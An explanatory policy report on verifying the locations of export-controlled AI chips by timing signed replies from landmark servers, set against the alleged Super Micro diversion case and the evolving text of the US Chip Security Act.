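# Location Verification for Export-Controlled AI Chips and the Chip Security Act

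## How can anyone check where an exported AI chip is?

Location verification is a way to check, from a distance, roughly where a computer chip is operating. AI chips are processors built to train or run large AI models, and sufficiently advanced ones fall under US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs those controls, requires a license to send these controlled chips to China, but it has no routine way to know where a chip ends up after it goes to a buyer in another country. Researchers have proposed that servers at known places send messages to the chip, which would send back signed replies. How quickly the replies arrived would limit how far the chip could be from each server.

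In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers, of conspiring to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China. The men were co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers containing the chips as if for its own use. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, after which a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press accounts often treat that whole sum as the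 value diverted, but the prosecutors' figure for servers sent to China is at least $510 million, and it covers only late April to mid-May 2025.

Moving a legally exported chip to a country or user not allowed to have it is usually called diversion. This case stands out for how the men allegedly hid it. Prosecutors say they staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the real ones were supposed to be. Super Micro's own auditors saw some of them in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, while surveillance cameras recorded them. A summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), adds that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases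 to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-center space for everything it ordered.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Much of the story is therefore still allegation. Super Micro is not a defendant.

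Even without fraud on this scale, BIS would struggle to follow chips after export. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that will run them, but others pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge it infeasible to trace the paperwork of every chip through that network. BIS has license applications and export filings, but these record what exporters have shipped, not what is in a given building today. BIS does not require owners to keep inventory logs, except under a program for pre-approved data centers.

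The remaining way to check is to visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These checks covered all controlled goods, not just chips. Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February that its resources were "spread thin" and could not keep up with the growing volume of violations. His enforcement arm had $87 million for fiscal 2025, about a sixth of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of spring.

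More visits would help, but the dummy servers were there to satisfy inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen, then ask a powered-on chip for cryptographic proof of its identity, which a non-working replica cannot provide. Location verification requests the same proof over the internet and times the response. A week after the indictment, a House committee advanced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

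### Three families of methods

Later work builds on the proposal in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The report compares three ways of locating a machine. The machine can work out its own position and report it, as a phone does with GPS. Someone else can infer the position from the machine's internet address, or from the Wi-Fi routers and cell towers within its range. Or trusted servers can time the machine's replies, a method called delay-based location verification.

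| Method | Typical precision | Hardware needed | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position reported by the chip (GPS) | about 3–100 m | a receiver with a clear view of the satellites | easy: one demonstration cost about $200 |
| Position inferred from network addresses or radio | about 50–500 m in cities | usually an antenna on the chip, for the radio versions | easy: one demonstration cost under $120 |
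| Delay-based | about 10–1,000 km | probably nothing new on the chip, but a network of timing servers | harder: the cheat must speed up the replies or copy the chip's key |

GPS is much more precise than the other methods, but civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin once used this technique to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem. Encrypted GPS exists, but the US military reserves it for its own use. Satellite reception is also poor in data centers because of the metal and radio interference. Internet addresses are no more reliable, since an ordinary VPN (a service that relays traffic through another location) can disguise them.

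Brass and Aarne think these methods might be enough for a company that is very afraid of being caught, but they object to relying on them for buyers with a reason to cheat. For those buyers, they prefer the least precise method, because a reply cannot arrive sooner than light could have carried it. An error of several hundred kilometers matters less when the question is which country a chip is in.

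O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, see satellite methods as a possible complement to timing, mainly for data centers close to a forbidden country's border. Europe's Galileo satellites, for instance, offer a signal that receivers can authenticate. Chip owners would probably have to install antennas to receive satellite signals.

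### How the timing check works

Brass and Aarne gave only an outline of much of the procedure. An unsigned follow-up, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and fills in most of the steps.

Location verification starts with landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places that send challenges to a chip and time the replies. An operator can rent these servers from cloud companies. The operator should place them where many chips go legally, and closer together near the borders of countries where the chips can't legally go. The servers also need direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

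The operator then calibrates the system by having the landmarks ping one another. Because the landmarks' positions are known, each ping pairs a delay with a true distance. The operator uses these pairs to draw a curve showing the greatest distance each delay is likely to represent. The curve sets a tighter limit than physics alone, but the limit is statistical, and about 5% of the observations lie beyond it. The operator also has to redo the curve regularly because networks change.

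Data-center firewalls normally block pings from outside, so the chip's owner must open a path for them. The chip makes an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near where the chip is supposed to be.

Each of those landmarks sends a challenge, a fresh random number, and starts its clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends back the signature. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody can reuse an old reply or prepare one in advance, because the number is new each time. The landmark does the timing, so the chip's owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

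The signature is a form of attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity or state, made with a secret key stored inside it. The manufacturer gives each chip its own key and issues a certificate that lets a landmark verify that key's signatures. A valid signature on a fresh challenge proves that the key produced the reply just now, but not where the key is, which the timing is meant to show. The signature identifies the chip only if the key has never left it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who could read the key could load it onto a second chip in a permitted country, and that the second chip would then answer every challenge in place of the one in China.

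Most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor (the CPU) handles it for them. The unsigned follow-up therefore requires that the CPU only relay messages the AI chip has signed, and never be able to sign for it. Suppose a smuggler leaves the CPU in Tokyo and takes the AI chip to Shanghai. If the CPU holds a copy of the key, it can answer from Tokyo in a few milliseconds, and the check doesn't detect the move. If it can only relay, it has to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature, and the response time measured by the landmark includes that detour. Newer designs that put the CPU and the AI chip in one unit make this separation of roles harder.

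Each landmark repeats the measurement, typically about 20 times, because internet traffic queues at busy points and the wait varies from moment to moment. It keeps the shortest round-trip time rather than the average because congestion can only add time, so the shortest measurement is closest to the delay of the cable itself.

Each landmark's result then gives a circle on the map, centered on the landmark, with the chip somewhere inside. The chip can only be where all the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues describe more elaborate ways to combine the results, including one that still works when an attacker controls some of the landmarks. An unusual route or a network fault can spoil any single session, so the operator repeats the procedure over hours or days and flags a chip only if the readings stay suspicious.

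Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and Nvidia now has its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald also note that a chip can respond only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. This limit matters in the Super Micro case because the real servers were supposedly in storage, where chips would not be expected to respond. The method would therefore have revealed nothing on the first day, though it would have looked increasingly suspicious as $2.5 billion worth of servers failed to respond for months.

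### From milliseconds to kilometers

The step from time to distance is simple arithmetic. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way delay in milliseconds and D is the distance in kilometers between the chip and the landmark, then

D ≤ 200 × T

The landmark measures the round-trip time, and T is half of it, so each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the bound. Half the round-trip time is only a rough estimate of the delay in one direction, since traffic often takes one route out and another back. But the bound on distance holds whatever the routes are, because each leg must cover at least the distance D, so the two together take at least 2 × D/200 milliseconds. Detours, queues and the time the chip spends computing its signature make the circle larger than necessary, but can't make it too small.

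What could make it too small is a signal faster than light in fiber. Radio and laser links through air or space run at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and a determined cheat might use one for part of the route. Against that possibility the landmark can apply a stricter rule:

D ≤ 300 × T

No signal of any kind can exceed this speed limit, but using it makes the circle's radius 50% larger and more than doubles its area.

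How useful either bound is depends on the question, and Brass and Aarne distinguish two. The harder one is where a chip is when it could be anywhere, and delay is a poor guide to that. They cite an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times farther away. The fiber formula converts 356 ms into a bound of 35,600 km, which is correct but rules nothing out, because no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. An owner who wants to mislead can make delay even less reliable by holding back replies to some landmarks and not others.

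Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is easier. A single quick reply to one landmark is enough, provided the nearest forbidden territory is farther from the landmark than D. Stalling does not help the owner, because a slower reply only widens the circle until it includes the forbidden country. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is there, but it leaves nobody able to rule that out.

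### The view from Osaka

Brass and Aarne work through an example with real ping times. A Japanese company buys an AI chip and installs it in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way delay between data centers in the two cities is 4.665 ms, so the chip is at most 4.665 × 200 = 933 km from Osaka. They conclude that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. (Part of North Korea does fall inside the circle, but they think it very unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 ms.)

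In the second case, the company resells the chip to a Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The delay to Osaka is now 24.24 ms, which means the chip must be within 4,848 km of Osaka. That circle covers most of China and a large area outside it. The measurement cannot rule out China, so an investigator has a reason to ask questions.

The two cases are closer than they look, because the Tokyo result only narrowly rules out China. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka in a straight line, which light in fiber could cover in 2 ms. Indirect cables and network equipment account for the rest of the 4.665 ms, and they more than double the radius of the circle, to 933 km. The nearest part of China to Osaka is the eastern tip of Jilin province, where the Chinese, Russian and North Korean borders meet. The city of Hunchun there is about 1,000 km from Osaka, compared with about 1,360 km for Shanghai,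 and the border is a few tens of kilometers closer than Hunchun. Another half a millisecond on the round trip would be enough for the circle to reach China.

The stricter rule assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the same 4.665 ms allows a distance of 4.665 × 300, or about 1,400 km. A circle of that radius includes both Hunchun and Shanghai, so the measurement no longer excludes China, even though the chip is still in Tokyo. Brass and Aarne expected chips that are where their owners say they are to fail the vacuum test often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

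The remedy is a landmark closer to the chip. For a chip in Tokyo, a landmark in Osaka can rule out China under the vacuum rule only if the one-way delay is at most a little over 3 ms. Light in fiber takes 2 ms to cover the straight-line distance between the two cities, which leaves about 1 ms for bends in the cable and switches along the way. A landmark in Tokyo leaves far more room for such delays. If the one-way delay between it and the chip is 1 ms, the chip must be within 300 km under the vacuum rule, and the nearest Chinese territory is more than 1,000 km away.

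Near a border, even a landmark in the same city as the chip may be unable to show that the chip is outside a restricted country. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, a detached part of Russia, which is also a restricted destination. A landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad for a nearby chip only if the round trip, including the time the chip needs to sign its reply, took less than one millisecond under the fiber rule or two-thirds of a millisecond under the vacuum rule.

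Regions closer to forbidden territory therefore need more landmarks. Brass and Aarne thought several each would probably be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. For East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, they wanted closer coverage, with each landmark serving one major city or subregion. They estimated a worldwide total of several dozen at most. A regulator that insisted on the vacuum rule would have to place landmarks closer to the chips and would probably need more of them.

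## How reliable is the check, and can it be fooled?

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tests on ordinary computers, and the best-known tests predate 2025. In 2022 Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz published VerLoc, a system for verifying the locations of members of a decentralized network. With 80 landmarks in Europe, sampled from a network of 3,500 machines, it had a median error under 100 km, according to the unsigned follow-up to Brass and Aarne's report. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) covers cases where people have a reason to lie about where their computers are, such as blockchain projects that pay members for wider coverage. According to the follow-up, its system had similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

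An error of 100 km matters little for a chip in the middle of Germany. But half of all estimates have larger errors than the median, some perhaps much larger, and both tests took place in regions with dense internet connections, while smugglers tend to work elsewhere. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald says smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country. The follow-up acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

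*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test closer to the real task, though on only one GPU server in the cloud. The researchers used reply times from 169 measurement probes to check which candidate locations were physically possible for the server. One probe returned a time that was impossible for its registered position, probably because that position was wrong, and the method discarded the reading.

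Less is public about the prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip. Transformer reports that it used Google cloud servers, which suggests that landmarks don't need special equipment. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page advocating for the bill, mentions "working prototypes" on H100s and says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), but cites no test for that figure. Neither of these accounts, nor Avellar and Grunewald's, names the builder or reports how many chips the demonstration covered. Nvidia has been vague about the accuracy of its own software, which also times replies. An official described it as on par with other internet-based services, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

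None of these tests covers a deployed fleet of AI chips. The most useful numbers for export controls would be how often chips that are where they are supposed to be fail the check and how often smuggled chips pass it. Neither rate can be calculated from a median error.

### Why honest chips can look suspicious

Indirect routing causes false alarms. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes 356 ms, as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, Slovakia. Shanghai is only about 870 km from Seoul, and light in fiber could make the round trip in under 9 ms. Detours and queues account for the rest. Response times measured from a landmark in Seoul therefore can't distinguish a chip that is legally in Bratislava from one smuggled to Shanghai.

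Internet traffic often doesn't take the shortest path, because its route depends on agreements between network operators. In Brass and Aarne's example, a message from Moscow to New York might pass through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. In countries with less developed networks, providers sometimes send even domestic traffic abroad and back.

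Repeating the measurement removes false alarms caused by temporary problems such as network congestion. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) sets a time limit that a chip at its reported location misses about once in 1,000 tries, and flags a chip only if it misses at least nine of its last 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a million for each run of 1,000 tries.

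A permanent detour breaks that assumption, because a chip with a bad route to the landmark will exceed the time limit in every test. The remedy is a closer landmark. For example, Vienna is about 55 km from Bratislava, and a 4 ms round trip between a landmark in Vienna and a chip in Bratislava would show that the chip is within 400 km of Vienna, which rules out Russia and China. If a chip still looks suspicious, the follow-up suggests tracing the route its traffic takes and asking the internet provider about it before opening an investigation.

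### Slow replies and fast ones

Anyone can slow a reply down. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attacks used added delay to shift a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This works against systems that estimate a computer's most likely location, but not against a strict time limit, because a chip doesn't pass the check if its reply is late. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that slowed replies could widen the range of possible locations to the entire globe, which would itself be a warning sign.

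For export controls, the operator has to use the limit to check that the area of possible locations excludes Kaliningrad. Some earlier systems instead accept a machine if the area includes its claimed location. A chip in Kaliningrad could pass that test as a chip in Gdansk if it slowed its replies until the area included both cities.

Slow replies can help hide smuggled chips. If thousands of chips in permitted locations miss the time limit because of bad network routes, investigators can't follow up every case, and a smuggled chip among them may never be investigated. Reducing false alarms therefore also makes smuggling easier to catch.

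The more serious attacks make a distant chip look near. One way to do this is to lease spare optical cable, called dark fiber, which avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that one strand between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and they expect that many potential adversaries already have access to such lines. Dark fiber can't defeat a limit based on the speed of light in fiber, but it can defeat a looser limit, or a tighter distance estimate that the operator has calibrated on ordinary traffic. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of slack in the round-trip limit can hide about 100 km of extra cable.

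The main defense is to put landmarks where even a perfect link would be too slow. Shanghai is about 1,760 km from Tokyo, so a round trip takes nearly 12 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a landmark in Tokyo accepts only replies that arrive within 6 ms, no link can make a chip in China pass the check. Private links are therefore a threat mostly near borders and where landmarks are sparse.

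For harder cases, Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private 5G cell at each approved site. In their simulations, response times for genuine replies varied by only 2.6 ms, and the system rejected every attempt to relay replies from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it could reliably reject only relays from 2,000 km away. The simulated cell served one device, but a real one might have to serve thousands of chips. The proposal also wouldn't work for existing chips, which lack the radio.

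An attacker who takes over a landmark doesn't need a fast link, because the landmark can report a false time. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. If one quick reply is enough to clear a chip, the attacker needs only one landmark. The operator can instead require several landmarks to agree, and Sheng and colleagues designed their system to tolerate a large share of dishonest participants. Brass and Aarne also warn that Chinese agents could physically tamper with any landmarks inside China.

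### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

A stolen key would defeat the check, however accurate the timing, because a device in a permitted country could use it to answer for the smuggled chip. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's secret key is on the chip itself and is very small and hard to remove. However, Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this part of its security to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and that specialized laboratory equipment could extract the key.

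Scale offers some protection against key theft, because each chip has its own key and a thief would have to repeat the work for every chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that a large data center project would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is weaker for private links, because one leased line could serve a whole building.

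Tee and Happel want to identify a chip by its physical quirks instead of a key. No two chips are made exactly alike. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it is a fingerprint. The landmark's random number changes the race each time. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for a large set of these numbers.

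The researchers tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, using two random numbers and running each one ten times on each chip, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and number, they used eight runs as the reference and tried to match the other two. Matching a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it 100% of the time.

These are good results for a small test, but a registry would have to tell far more chips apart. Tee and Happel also say that they still need to show that fingerprints stay stable after shipping and across temperatures, and that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to fake its fingerprint. For now, fingerprinting is better at showing which chip has replied than at helping to show where it is, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the few milliseconds that separate Tokyo from Shanghai.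 If the running time varied by 1%, the extra 29 ms could hide about 2,900 km. An owner who found a way to run the program faster could also use the time saved to hide extra distance.

### Chips that don't reply

A smuggler may not need any of these tricks. A chip in Shanghai can keep working behind a firewall that blocks the landmarks, which will then get no response. They also get no response from a chip in a shipping crate, on a warehouse shelf or in a data center kept off the internet for security. Broken chips don't respond either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year without any smuggling.

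A missing reply is informative only if the operator knows that the chip should be replying. The operator therefore needs a chip registry that records each chip's identity, owner and declared location. To keep the registry up to date, the follow-up would require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. If a chip registered as running in Malaysia hasn't replied for weeks, the operator has a specific lead and an owner to question.

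The check also needs a consequence, or a smuggler will simply let the chip be listed as missing. The mildest is an investigation, perhaps followed by a refusal to let the buyer have more chips. A stronger one is to make the chip slow down or stop when it fails the check. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, each successful reply earns the chip permission to run for a short time. Cutting the connection would therefore stop a smuggler's chip once the permission expired, but a long enough network fault would do the same to an honest owner's. The follow-up would allow such measures only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security.

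Even without automatic penalties, the replies would help BIS decide which chips to investigate. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the agency has "no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas. Chips that reply quickly are probably where they should be, so BIS could focus on the rest.

Location verification cannot detect remote use. A company in China can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without moving any chips, and those chips would pass every location check. The follow-up treats remote use as outside the scope of location verification and a matter for other controls.

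### Comparison with inspections

Inspectors can detect some things the landmarks cannot, including chips that are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald give their own judgments of how effective each option would be, but no fleet-scale test supports their "high" rating for delay-based checks.

| Method | Expected effectiveness | Chips that are switched off | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | high | visible | expensive; owners can stage equipment |
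| Remote video inspection | medium | visible if on camera | fake or altered video |
| Delay-based check | high | not visible | silence, fast links, stolen keys |

An on-site inspector can test whether a server works and check its labels for tampering. A careful inspector might have caught the dummy servers in the Super Micro case this way. But visits take a lot of staff time, and each one shows only what is there that day.

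Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing feed in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that cryptographically prove their identity and placing each in view of another, so that tampering with one is caught on video. An auditor can also direct employees through the building on a live video call and ask them to do unexpected things, such as open a certain rack or hold up a code.

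Another proposed test works whether or not a chip is running. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner whose chips are in China would struggle to meet the deadline. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a swapped serial number.

Avellar and Grunewald would combine these methods. Delay-based checks would run continuously, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk buyers and sites where something looked wrong.

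### What it would cost

Published cost estimates seem to conflict. In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald gave a similar figure for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. They credit Brass and Aarne for these numbers, but the 2024 report contains no such annual figure. An estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, which Transformer attributes to IAPS, gives the same range.

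The two estimates assume different numbers of landmarks and different costs for each one. Brass and Aarne assumed at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, forty landmarks would cost $900,000 over three years. The later estimate assumes more landmarks, each costing about 4 to 12 times as much a year to run. The larger network is probably closer to what a system meant to catch determined smugglers would need, because strict time limits require landmarks close to the chips.

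Either way, the cost would be small for the chipmakers that Avellar and Grunewald expect to run the landmarks. Even $12.5 million is about a seventh of what BIS's enforcement arm had for fiscal 2025. But these estimates cover software and servers, and BIS would still have to pay investigators to follow up on chips that fail the check.

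## What would the Chip Security Act require, and how far has it got?

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require safeguards against diversion for exported AI chips. It is not yet law. Congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, for fiscal 2027, but as of December 4, 2026 they had not released the final text. The wording matters because the original bill would have required location verification for every chip it covered, while a later version would let Commerce accept inspections or a company's written assurances instead.

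Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Both bills have had bipartisan support. Huizenga's first seven cosponsors were three Republicans and four Democrats, including Bill Foster of Illinois. By March 2026 Cotton's bill had nine sponsors, six Republicans and three Democrats, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

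The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the bill's whole text when it approved it in March 2026. On June 28, Huizenga filed a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as a proposed addition to the NDAA. Its wording may differ in places from the committee's, but the main choices are the same. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the committee's version, also mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers.

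### Which chips and which safeguards

Both versions identify chips by their codes on the Commerce Department's export control list, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The June text excludes products not designed or marketed for data centers, as well as ordinary CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic. A gaming card powerful enough to fall under 3A090 would have needed location verification under the original bills, but not under the June text.

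The requirement would apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or passes to a new user within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would need no new safeguard as long as they stayed where they were.

The original bills required "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". They left the method to Commerce, as long as it was feasible on the day the bill became law. The revision asks instead for a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or any other country that Commerce names. The June text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

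- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place Commerce approved for the chips;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, one of its subsidiaries or another organization that Commerce considers reliable;
- "ping-based location verification", which is the delay-based check with landmarks;
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

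The bill calls these company statements attestations, but they are unrelated to the cryptographic proof that a chip produces. An American company can use this option only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The option would suit a US cloud company running its own data center in Malaysia. The condition mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign organization on Commerce's reliable list would have to meet it too.

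The broader list is almost as old as the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025, already listed company statements alongside ping-based checks. But its last option allowed other mechanisms only if they achieved "geolocation verification". By June 2026 that phrase was gone, and a mechanism no longer had to establish where a chip was if it could show that the chip had not gone to a forbidden country.

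The revision also makes clear that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs new hardware. Commerce would therefore not have to adopt a design like the one by Rajaraman and colleagues, which adds a 5G radio and lets a chip's permission to run expire. The original bills required Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips function and to check what computations exported chips perform, but the June text drops both studies.

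Commerce could also waive the requirements, which the original bills did not allow. To do so, it would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export control powers had not solved the problems caused by competing foreign chips. It would then have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. A complaint from chipmakers about lost sales would not meet this test on its own.

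### Reports and records

Under the original bills, a company with an export license would have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. But a company that didn't look for these problems would rarely have anything to report.

The June revision would let Commerce set a more sensitive trigger for reporting. Commerce's rule "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding to its landmarks could therefore lead to a report even without evidence of smuggling. The trigger is narrower in one respect, because it covers only destinations of concern. Under the original bills, a company would also have had to report an unapproved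 move from Malaysia to Thailand.

Both versions would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. A delay-based check needs this kind of registry, but neither version requires Commerce to create one. The revision would make a complete registry easier to build, because Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. Under the original bills, it could ask only companies with an export license or other authorization.

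The Congressional Budget Office expects the companies to have this information readily available, so it considers their costs small. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would write the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate has no separate item for investigating chips that fail a check.

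### When the duties would begin

All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If the president signed it on December 31, 2026, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | Bills as introduced | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | no such step | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | no such step | September 27, 2027 |
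| Exported chips must have a mechanism | June 29, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |
| Companies must report problems to BIS | June 29, 2027 | December 31, 2027, if Commerce includes the duty |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms become compulsory | December 31, 2029, if Commerce finds any appropriate | December 31, 2030, if Commerce chooses to require them |

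These dates bind Commerce, and exporters would have no new duty until the department issued its rule, so a late rule would delay everything that follows. The last date in the revised version could also move, because Commerce would repeat its study every year for three years. A requirement based on the final study, due at the end of 2031, could come as late as the end of 2033.

In the final step, the original bills said that Commerce "shall" require stronger mechanisms, and the June text says that it "may". The difference is smaller than it looks, because under both versions Commerce would first decide whether any stronger mechanism was appropriate. A reluctant department could therefore have avoided the original duty by finding that none was. The June text would also let it find a mechanism appropriate and still not require it.

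### The price of flexibility

The revision would give smugglers up to six more months before the first safeguards took effect. The Super Micro case suggests how much they could smuggle in that time.

The audits are a bigger concern because the June text requires them to be periodic, but not unannounced or independent. An owner who knows when an auditor will arrive has time to stage the building, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. If Commerce accepted scheduled audits from every buyer, the whole industry could comply with the Chip Security Act without using landmarks to time any chip's replies.

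Commerce could reject weak audits for not providing "reliable verification". But the June text applies that standard only as far as it is consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, so Commerce would largely decide how strict the law was.

There are good reasons not to prescribe one method. Timing checks do not work in data centers that stay off the internet, and they remain unproven on a large fleet of AI chips. If they worked badly, Congress would find it harder to amend a statute than Commerce would to amend a regulation. The June text also lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. Commerce could accept written assurances from a US cloud company and require frequent timing checks, backed by inspections, from a little-known reseller near China. This would put the most effort where diversion is most likely. Commerce would also have to explain how its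 rules apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, where a fixed method might break local law.

Congress could close the largest gap and keep most of this flexibility by adding either of two requirements missing from the June text. It could require audits to be unannounced and independent, or require a technical check for buyers that Commerce considers high-risk.

### From the AI Action Plan to the defense bill

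In July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that agencies explore location verification for advanced chips. Supporters have used this to present the bill as part of the president's policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says the bill "directly supports" the plan and benefited from the administration's technical assistance. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, says it advances the plan "by implementing location verification". Both statements go somewhat beyond the evidence, because the plan recommended exploring the technology, not requiring it, and the committee's version of the bill would let Commerce choose something else.

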